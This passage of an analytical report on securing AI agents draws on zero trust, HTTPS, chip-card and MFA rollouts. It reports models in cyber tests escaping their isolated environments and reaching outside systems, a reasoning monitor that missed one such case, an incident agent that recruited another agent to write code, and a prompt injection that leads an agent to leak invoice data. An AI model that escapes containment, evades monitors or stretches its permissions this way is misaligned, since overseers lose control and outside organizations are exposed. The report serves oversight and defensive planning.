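Anthropic was already strengthening its defenses when most of these tests took place. From early April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. These are zero trust measures, and Anthropic seems to have put them in place within months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the work overlooked its evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The gap was in systems that another company ran, as it was for several of the Pentagon's smaller agencies.

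The same post from August 31 admits that the tests had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added several more layers:

- **Checks on isolation.** Outside testers should confirm that an environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin.
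- **Live blocking.** An automated monitor looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.
- **Stated limits.** The instructions should specify what the model may touch, and should forbid internet access instead of merely asserting that there isn't any.
- **Tasks that can be completed.** Testers should confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one.

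Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them too. When it checked its own recent tests, it found more configuration errors that models had used, though none led to harm outside the test environment.

It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents, and the new live blocking caught them reliably. A second kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Google's Beyond Zero design would face the same risk wherever it relied on an AI to judge an agent's intent.

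The tests used incidents that Anthropic already understood, so the results don't show how well the monitors will catch new kinds of failure.

### METR's review

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has looked at Anthropic's monitoring more broadly. It reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (acting against their developers' intentions) to be low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

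The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four incidents directly, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. That investigation should be a better test, because METR can look for problems that Anthropic didn't describe.

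### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission is the first regulator known to have used the EU's AI Act to ask how these companies contain their models. The law requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate the dangers those models pose and take steps to limit them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October, without naming the companies, that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how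 models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission hasn't opened a formal investigation, although some October headlines described this as one. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organizations in the EU.

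The AI Act may not cover these cases, because it exempts research and the models were being tested when they entered other organizations' systems. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and wins, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would give companies a financial reason to verify isolation that voluntary guidance doesn't provide. If the exemption holds, the rules would apply least to research, where developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

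### How often do agents cause harm?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI agents are involved in security incidents. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The effects included data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). But the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement doesn't define an incident, so an agent that emailed the wrong customer and one that deleted a database might both count. It also doesn't give the number of agents the respondents had, so a company with one incident among ten agents looks the same as a company with one among 10,000.

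Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It is unclear how many of the runs had a working internet connection. If some had none, the rate among the rest must be higher. All the runs were exercises in breaking into computers, with the usual safeguards turned off. An agent that processes invoices has no such instructions, so it should be much less likely to attack anyone. But it may run far more often, and it starts with valid access to a real company's money.

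Organizations can also count only the incidents they recognize. In the Aembit survey, just 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's. The rest may record an agent's mistake as an employee's.

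## Is zero trust the right precedent for AI agents?

Zero trust is a good precedent for only part of the work of securing AI agents. Its slow adoption is probably the best guide to how long organizations will take to decide what agents may do inside old systems. Identities, credentials and gateways for agents may spread faster than zero trust did, because a few suppliers can build them in and turn them on for every customer. Encrypted web traffic and chip payment cards both went from a minority of uses to roughly 90% or more within about seven years, once someone had the power to pressure the holdouts.

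### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how long it will take to secure its AI agents. It could list the tasks, estimate the time for each and add them up, which forecasters call the inside view. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took elsewhere. Reference class forecasting formalizes the outside view, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces it to 1979 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects (the reference class), works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that range. The hospital would then move its own estimate toward the group's average and widen the range of dates it considers plausible.

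But every project belongs to many groups at once. The philosopher Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Like zero trust, the hospital's project overhauls who can reach what, so it might take more than a decade and never quite finish. But it also involves turning on features in software the hospital buys, as with MFA, so the supplier might do much of it in a few years.

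*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (2013), which covers transport projects, says that choosing a reference class is harder for projects with new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. It says such projects should still benefit from the method. For agents, it makes sense to split the work into parts and find a comparison for each, because giving an agent an identity has little in common with deciding which refunds it may issue.

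### Why securing agents could go faster

Google spent years matching up records of laptops it already owned, but an agent built on a cloud platform can get an identity when somebody creates it. In *What's new in IAM*, Hemrajani describes how Google Cloud can automatically issue agents their own cryptographic identities, separate from those of people and ordinary service accounts. A company that starts its first agent this way has no old agents to bring up to standard. This advantage shrinks with every agent deployed without controls, and surveys suggest that many already have been.

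Agents' actions can also pass through relatively few points, whereas under zero trust an organization had to put a gateway in front of one old application after another. Google's new Agent Gateway can apply rules to all connections on its cloud between agents, and between agents and tools. It works with an access proxy that is on by default. But Hemrajani writes that agent traffic "can now be routed" through the gateway, so customers apparently still have to set up that routing. The proxy for agents was also in preview (open for trial before general release) when Google announced it at its 2026 cloud conference.

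Microsoft's central platform for agents, Agent 365, also covers those from other suppliers. Microsoft (2026) reported on November 17 that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents on the platform since it launched in May. By comparison, most federal agencies still lack a complete and current inventory of their networked devices. But nobody knows how many agents are missing from Microsoft's registry, and registering an agent doesn't necessarily restrict it. Microsoft itself says the growth in agents raises questions such as who owns each one and what risk it carries.

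Suppliers can build in finer controls too. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes such controls in Claude Cowork, an agent product from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. An administrator can remove a single action, such as deleting records, from the agent's tools for the whole company. In sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, the tokens for connected services stay outside the agent's sandbox, and a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure blocks connections to unapproved destinations. The supplier builds these controls once, and thousands of customers can use them.

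The same controls cover less when an agent works through a web browser or a command line. Clinton warns that an agent could use an engineer's browser to delete something in a live system, even if nobody gave it a deletion tool. Price also limits who can use some controls. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), some of Microsoft's new risk controls for agents require its E7 license, which a small charity may not have.

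### What AI can do for the paperwork

AI might also speed up the inventories and policy work that held back zero trust. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes the best-documented example, a US Army tool. The Army team first spent five months matching the Pentagon's 91 target-level zero trust activities to thousands of small, testable requirements that Army systems already have to meet under older security rules. The tool reads a system's existing test results and produces a baseline of the zero trust activities the system already satisfies. One AI agent checks for compliance. If it finds a failure, a second agent identifies the gap and points to the relevant policies and documents.

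In a pilot on the Army's food management system, the tool finished in about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert. If a week means 40 working hours, that is 480 times as fast. The Army put the tool's accuracy at 89%. If that is the share of the 91 activities it judged correctly, it got about ten wrong, and somebody would have to recheck much of the list to find them. Rechecking would make the time saving smaller than 480-fold, though probably still large. This is also limited evidence, because it comes from one pilot described by the Army, which was looking for more system owners to try the tool.

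Even a perfect version would speed up only the assessment. It couldn't assess a system that nobody has tested, and the organization would still have to buy gateways and rewrite old programs. Several of the Pentagon's smaller agencies were waiting for another organization to decide what it would provide, and a faster baseline assessment would not have shortened that wait. AI is likely to help most where an organization already has good records but too few people to read them.

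### Why it could go slower

AI agents often need access to old systems. If a hospital's 20-year-old records system can only grant access to every patient's records or none, giving the agent a modern identity won't change that. The hospital would still face the hardest part of zero trust, which is limiting access in systems that weren't built for it.

An agent's behavior can also change while its permissions stay the same. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic handle incidents. It could read logs, post in the chat program Slack, and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from the model Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, so the important control still worked. But the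 agent had used its permission to post in Slack to get code written. An organization that sets careful limits may have to reconsider them with every new model, which someone managing an inventory of laptops never had to do.

Employees can also create agents without asking anyone. Clinton argues that refusing their requests makes this worse, because it "produces shadow adoption", in which people use agents where the security team can't see them. The team then gets no records of what the agents do and generally can't switch them off. According to Clinton, people bypass security because the approved route is slow.

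Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when security teams approve them. The argument still has force, since NIST has seen employees running agents on their own laptops under their own accounts. But refusing can still reduce the number of agents in use. Suppose 100 employees ask for an agent, the company refuses, and 20 go ahead anyway. The company then has 20 agents it can't see instead of 100 it can. Which is worse depends on what those agents can reach and whether the company would have restricted the 100. Approving every request without controls could easily be the worst choice, and Clinton agrees that it leads to incidents.

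The case is strongest for giving employees a quick, approved way to build agents. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own on an internal platform where the security team could see the agents. A similar platform elsewhere would give employees less reason to hide theirs. If a company takes three months to review each request, it will probably have many hidden agents by the time it finishes its policy.

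Delay therefore does more harm here than it did with zero trust. An organization that postponed zero trust kept the network it already had, but one that postpones controls on agents may add thousands of agents in the meantime. Some evidence suggests that businesses are holding back. According to *Okta's Businesses at Work 2026 Report*, from Auth0, 82% of businesses have "limited to moderate" adoption of agents, and concerns about identity are slowing them down. However, Auth0's parent, Okta, sells identity products, and "moderate" could describe a company with hundreds of agents. If the caution is real, security teams have more time than Microsoft's 50 million registrations suggest.

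### Encrypted web traffic

A website needs a digital certificate before browsers will make an encrypted ("https") connection to it. In September 2015 a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate. It gave certificates away and automated their installation and renewal. According to the Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs the service, the share of connections worldwide that were encrypted, as measured in Firefox, rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, used Firefox data to show that the share grew by about one percentage point every four months before the launch and about one point a month afterwards. At the old pace, a rise of 50 points would have taken nearly 17 years.

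Free certificates made encryption easy, but site owners could still ignore it. In 2017 Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "not secure", at first only those that collected passwords or card numbers. Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* reports that 71 of the 100 top websites used encryption by default that year, up from 37 a year earlier. The warnings and the free certificates were spreading at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit.

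Google tightened the rule as the number of unencrypted sites fell. By around 2020, 95% to 99% of page loads in Chrome used encryption, up from 30% to 45% in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Progress then largely stopped. On October 21, 2026, Chrome began asking all users by default before it opens an unencrypted public site. The older label appeared only after the connection had already exposed the user's data, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). In 2015, a prompt would have interrupted people on half of all pages, which would have been intolerable. In a 2025 trial, the typical user saw fewer than one prompt a week.

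Most of what remains unencrypted is on private networks, such as company intranets and the setup pages of office equipment. Thompson and colleagues found that excluding these raised the encrypted share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. Certificates are harder to get for private addresses because many networks use the same addresses, so no single owner can prove control. The new prompt doesn't apply to these sites by default. Encryption therefore spread to almost all public sites but stalled on internal systems, where many business agents will work.

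### Chip payment cards

A chip card produces a new code for each payment, so a thief who copies the data can't easily make a working duplicate. In 2011 and 2012, the US card networks announced that from October 1, 2015, a merchant who couldn't read a customer's chip would bear the loss from certain kinds of fraud, which the bank that issued the card had borne until then. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the share of in-person credit card payments in which a terminal read a chip rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The share for ordinary debit cards rose similarly.

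Merchants responded quickly. US locations that accepted Visa chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.7 million in December 2017, or 59% of merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Says Counterfeit Fraud At Chip-Enabled Merchants Plummets 70 Percent* (2018). Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change. Gas stations got a five-year extension, to October 2020.

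Adopting chip cards did not reliably reduce fraud. On debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back up to 9.1 cents in 2021. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled, from 1.6 cents to 4.5. Hayashi suggests that criminals may have made counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips, which cause terminals to fall back on the magnetic stripe. American cards also often work without a PIN, so a card's chip does little to stop someone from using a stolen one. On the networks that traditionally require a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7.

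Visa's 70% drop at merchants with chip terminals fits these figures if criminals moved to terminals that still read the stripe. A company that puts its agents behind a gateway but leaves an older, direct route open for emergencies should expect attackers to look for that route.

### Multi-factor authentication

Microsoft's experience with MFA is the closest of the three to the agent problem, because Microsoft first tried to persuade people to use MFA, then made it free, then turned it on by default, and then required it. Microsoft began requiring its consumer account holders to register a second proof of identity in 2013, and hacking of those accounts fell by more than 80% (Microsoft, 2023). It could not simply do the same for businesses, which set their own policies. After years of promotion, only 0.7% of business users had MFA in 2017.

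In 2018 Microsoft made multi-factor authentication (MFA) free for every business customer. A year later, usage was 1.8%. It was growing by about one percentage point a year, a rate at which full adoption would have taken most of a century, though Microsoft estimated another 50 years. In 2019 Microsoft began turning MFA on by default for new customers, and more than 80% of them left it on. This change and the pandemic's effect on office work raised usage above 25%. In 2022 Microsoft started extending the default to existing customers who had never changed their security settings, and by November 2023 overall usage had reached 37%.

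Requiring multifactor authentication (MFA) raised adoption further within the groups the requirements covered. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* reports that by March 2025 its requirement applied to all customers who signed in to the main website for managing its cloud. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) describes a similar rule for people who contribute code there. Nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 complied, and support requests about MFA fell by a third, because GitHub had spent a year improving the process. At Okta, a requirement announced in 2024 brought MFA to 100% of customers' administrators by August 2025. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) found that only 70% of all employees at Okta's customers had MFA in January 2025, and that larger organizations lagged behind smaller ones.

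These rules had gaps too. Microsoft says an administrator whose staff couldn't log in could run a script to postpone its requirement. Although this is one of the firmest security requirements in business computing, it also exempts the accounts that software uses, which are the kind an agent is supposed to have.

### What made these changes fast

| Change | Who paid | Who benefited | Who could force it |
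|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web | Let's Encrypt's sponsors, plus some of site owners' time | Visitors and site owners | Browser makers |
| Chip cards | Banks for cards, merchants for terminals | Mainly banks, whose fraud losses fell | Card networks |
| MFA in the cloud | Providers, and customers' IT staff | Customers and the people whose data they hold | Cloud providers |
| Zero trust | Each adopter | The adopter and the people whose data it holds | Nobody for most organizations |

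The comparison is biased toward the faster changes in two ways. First, they are well known partly because they succeeded, so a forecaster who picks only from famous cases will be too optimistic. Second, their dates start when somebody began pushing for the change, although websites could already use encryption in the 1990s and some countries had begun moving to chip cards in the 2000s. Counted the same way, zero trust in the US government began with the 2021 order and is five years old instead of more than twenty. Its adoption is still well behind where the encrypted web was after five years.

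In all three faster cases, an outside party could put strong pressure on holdouts. A shop that disliked the chip rule could hardly stop taking Visa, and few site owners could do without visitors who used Chrome. Only some agents are subject to this kind of pressure. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic can set terms for agents on their own platforms, and MCP could do the same for everything that connects through it, though it still leaves authorization optional. None of them controls an agent that an employee runs on a laptop with borrowed passwords.

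The task was also small and nearly the same for everyone. A bakery and an airline need the same kind of certificate. Much of the work of securing agents is similar, including giving them separate identities, issuing short-lived tokens and blocking unknown network addresses. Deciding which actions an agent may take is more like zero trust, because a supplier can't know which refunds a shop considers proper or which records a nurse's AI assistant should open.

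Microsoft's figures suggest that a default matters much more than a low price. Security defaults for agents are arriving unevenly. Google's access proxy is on by default for traffic that reaches it, while some toolkits for building agents leave developers to add their own checks on each call. Defaults also work best when few customers need exceptions, and owners whose agents can't do their jobs under the default have a strong reason to turn the default off.

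Outsiders could also check compliance easily. A browser can detect whether a site uses encryption, and a card network can detect whether a terminal read the chip. Researchers can also test whether a public MCP server requires a login, but they can't tell from outside whether a company's payroll agent has more access than it needs, and the company may not know either.

Chip cards also had a rule that moved the loss to whoever had failed to install the control. Such a rule is mostly missing for agents. A shop whose assistant sends $900 to a stranger already bears that loss, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. But if the assistant leaks customers' records, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in how the shop set it up, and there is no equivalent of a card network to charge the shop for that harm.

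## Which organizational obstacles should be expected?

Most of the obstacles that slowed zero trust should also slow efforts to limit AI agents. The hardest to remove will probably be old systems that offer only all-or-nothing permissions, and people who approve agents' requests without reading them. Missing inventories and shared logins should improve sooner, because the companies that supply agent platforms can do much of that work for their customers. These ratings are judgments about the period to the end of 2028:

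| Obstacle | Expected severity | What would show the rating is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No complete list of agents and their access | High now, falling where agents run on shared platforms | Outside auditors search for unlisted agents and rarely find any |
| Responsibility split among several parties | High in large, decentralized organizations | Most survey respondents name the same owner for agents' access |
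| Old systems with all-or-nothing permissions | High, and slow to improve | Makers of old payroll and records systems add limits for single records |
| Standing exceptions for useful agents | High | Organizations publish their exceptions, and most expire on time |
| Approval fatigue | High wherever people approve single actions | Reviewers catch most planted requests, even late in the day |
| Too few staff and too little money | Moderate | Well-funded organizations are far ahead of poor ones |
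| Compliance judged by plans and purchases | High in government and regulated industries | Auditors routinely test whether controls block forbidden actions |
| Outside software that won't accept a customer's rules | Moderate for large customers, high for small ones | Small suppliers adopt a common standard for outside policy decisions |

### Incomplete lists of agents

Federal agencies have had trouble listing even their sensors, and a list of agents goes out of date much faster. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Even if that prediction is ten times too high, the average company would add about 14 agents a day over those three years, and a team that updated its list every quarter could fall more than 1,200 agents behind. The list also has to record what each agent can reach.

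Government agencies have already struggled to inventory their uses of AI, which is a simpler task than inventorying individual AI agents because uses change more slowly. GAO examined the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about meeting federal AI requirements.

Google solved its inventory problem by merging its records and refusing connections from devices that weren't in them. A company could similarly let employees create agents only on a platform that registers each one, and refuse connections from unregistered agents. Like any registry, this would miss agents that run on an employee's login.

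### Responsibility split among several parties

Several small Pentagon agencies lacked complete zero trust plans because each relied on a larger organization for its network. Four parties can easily share responsibility for an agent: the business unit that requests it, the IT department that runs it, the security team that sets its limits, and the outside supplier that updates the model. If the online shop's assistant pays a stranger $900, each party can plausibly argue that another should have prevented it.

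MeriTalk describes a report, based on a survey of 100 federal respondents, that urges cyber leaders to "clarify ownership across IT, cybersecurity, operations, mission teams, and external partners". This is difficult because so many groups are involved. The Pentagon made progress when it moved decisions from many organizations to one. A company could name one owner for each agent, whose access would expire unless the owner renewed it every few months. The owner should probably come from the business unit, whose staff know, for example, which refunds are proper, but the security team needs the power to overrule the owner.

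### Old systems and outside software

Tom Vazdar, a cybersecurity professor quoted in ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*, calls legacy infrastructure "the most persistent obstacle" to zero trust. Google had to build tunnels or grant exceptions for programs that couldn't meet its new network's requirements. Similarly, an old payroll system may force a company to give an agent access to every record.

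Newer tools can have a similar problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared broad "read", "write" and "admin" permissions with human reviewers' descriptions of what 120 agent tools can do. The permission captured a tool's main effect 76% of the time, but all its effects for only 17% of the tools. For example, a "write" permission for a calendar might also let an agent email everyone invited to a meeting. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the match is probably better for ordinary ones.

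A company can sometimes work around an old system without replacing it. For example, it can write a small program that holds the broad payroll credential, so that the agent never receives it and can only call one function, which changes the hours on a single record. But somebody has to write and maintain such a program for each old system, so this obstacle should last longest.

When a supplier runs the software, customers may be unable to enforce their own access rules and must depend on the supplier, as Snowflake's customers did for mandatory MFA. A large bank can refuse to buy a service that ignores its rules, but a small hospital usually has to accept what is on offer. The hospital may not have written any rules, however, and ITPro cites the strategist Paulo Cardoso do Amaral, who expects small organizations to benefit from suppliers that build zero trust into their platforms. Outside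 software may therefore hold back organizations that have good access rules while helping those that have none.

### Exceptions for agents that people like

Microsoft left old systems alone partly for fear of disrupting the business, and managers will have the same reason to leave a popular agent's permissions alone. Suppose a sales agent fails in its first week because its permissions are too narrow. The security team gives it access to the whole customer database until someone can work out the right limits. The agent then starts to bring in sales, and nobody wants to narrow its access and risk breaking it again.

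Programmers already make exceptions of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running a command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. 62% of users had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Anthropic published these figures to argue for a replacement it had built, but they come from users' actual settings.

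Google limited its exceptions by giving each an owner and an expiry date that software enforced. Some suppliers want to go further with agents. In *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026), a sponsored interview in Help Net Security, Chris Webber of the security company Teleport recommends running each agent in an environment that starts with no privileges and disappears when the work is done. Teleport sells such environments. They would stop a temporary permission from lasting longer than its task, but staff who have to request the same access every morning will soon ask for permanent access.

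### How much approval people can do

Companies already have trouble with access reviews, a slower kind of approval in which managers check every few months whether each employee still needs their permissions. Zluri surveyed 215 people with a say over these reviews at US companies with 500 to 5,000 employees. According to NHIMG's *Access review deadlines are slipping in enterprise identity governance*, 41% of enterprises missed their deadlines. In SailPoint's *The future of identity governance* (2026), 30% of security leaders cite reviewer fatigue as a major threat. Both Zluri and SailPoint sell software that automates these reviews.

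Agents' requests arrive all day. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, or 400,000 actions in total. It sends a small share of them to a person, who needs 30 seconds for each:

| Share sent to a person | Requests a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | about 17 hours |
| 2% | 8,000 | about 67 hours |

If one person can review for six hours a day, the company needs about three reviewers at 0.5% and eleven at 2%. At 0.5%, a single reviewer working a full eight hours would leave a backlog of 1,040 requests at the end of the first day and add another 1,040 the next. Customers would wait for refunds, and the business unit would question whether the agent was worth buying.

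Thirty seconds per decision is a reasonable assumption for a reviewer who reads the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. With a bare prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds and volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the display showed the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action, the median was 33 seconds and volunteers still approved 24% of the unsafe requests. Those sessions had only 12 decisions each, while each of the company's three reviewers would make more than 600 a day.

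People can also approve requests much faster. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, one person could clear the company's 2,000 daily requests in four and a half hours. A manager would see an empty queue and no complaints, and might conclude that the process worked.

The manager has three choices, which are to hire more reviewers, send fewer requests to them, or let them hurry. Hiring costs money every year, and its benefit is a theft that doesn't happen. The other two choices cost nothing until something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before any failure, so a company shouldn't expect a warning that its reviewers have stopped reading. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*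 (2026) also lists a slower effect, in which reviewers lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake.)

### What reviewers do in practice

Many people who use agents admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

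Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but that proves little by itself because most prompts are probably harmless. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped the command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

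The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people might take more care with real systems. But dangerous requests should be rarer in real work. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and people who saw a bare prompt caught 45% of them. In Anthropic's test, there was one dangerous command per session. A reviewer at a company might go for weeks without seeing a dangerous request, and would then have reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

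Reviewers of AI-written code seem to relax over time too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved in that time, which would justify some of the change. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

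Some users stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Requiring approval for more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who misses more and more once their workload exceeds a limit. Sending the reviewer every action let more of the dangerous actions through than sending only some. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation illustrates the risk but doesn't establish its size.

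### What narrower rules change

A company can reduce the number of actions people must review by deciding most cases in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a method in which software first refuses actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk actions, and finally sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do.

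Suppose the company applies this to its 2,000 daily requests. It approves 1,500 because they are refunds to the original card for goods the warehouse has scanned. It refuses another 400 because they would send money to accounts the company has never dealt with. If a few of those are legitimate, staff can set up the new accounts themselves. One person could review the remaining 100 in five hours, spending three minutes on each to look at the order and the customer's history.

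People also seem to review requests more carefully when they get fewer, larger ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This supports NIST's idea of approving a course of action in advance.

Software can take over much of the remaining review. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most prompts, uses an AI model to judge actions that the fixed rules don't settle. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At the company with 200 agents, that rate would produce about 1,600 blocks a day, nearly as many as in the 0.5% case. But the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in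 a session.

The same version missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, though there were only 52 such cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of work is sensible because it saves human attention for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Who writes the rules also matters, because employees may not set good limits for their own agents. Yan let some participants, none of whom worked in software, set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions the system asked them about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% among participants who were asked to approve every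 action.

Rules about single actions can also miss a problem that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that should send only summary totals to an auditor. Hostile text leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so software has to track where the file's contents came from to catch the violation. A monitor that did this detected 89% of violations in the researchers' tests.

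### Too few people, and the wrong evidence of progress

Federal officials often blamed gaps in their zero trust plans on a lack of staff and money. Money may be less of a problem for AI agents, since Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to grow from $4.8 billion in 2027 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Finding people who understand both security and the business process will be harder. The Pentagon eased its staff shortage with a shared service that many small agencies could join, and companies can do something similar by running their agents on one platform.

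The shortage will also encourage organizations to give security work to agents. Harper reports that DISA's director thinks the Defense Department must conduct cyber defense "agentically" to keep up with attackers. Agents that change firewall settings need strict limits themselves, so automating one team's work creates more work for another.

Organizations may also measure progress by plans and purchases rather than by the protection in place. Bracken reports that most large federal agencies have "fully developed plans" for zero trust, but a plan alone doesn't block any access. Similarly, a company could buy a gateway for its agents and report the purchase to its board while half of its agents still connect directly. Few organizations seem complacent so far, since Gartner found in April that only 13% thought they had the right governance for agents, but the risk of complacency grows once they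 have bought something.

A company has to create its own evidence that its limits on agents work, because outsiders can't check them the way browsers could check websites' encryption. It can measure enforcement coverage directly by having each agent attempt a harmless version of a forbidden action, such as a one-cent payment to an unapproved test account, and recording how many attempts the controls block.

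### Six forecasts for the end of 2028

These probabilities are judgments, not the output of a statistical model. If a forecast depends on a survey or audit that nobody publishes by the forecast's deadline, it counts as neither right nor wrong.

1. **Fewer than half of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey will report a real-time inventory of their agents: 80%.** The share was 21% in the 2026 survey that Strata sponsored, so it would have to more than double. Registers built into agent platforms could make that happen, especially at companies that use a single supplier. A repeat of the survey question would settle it.

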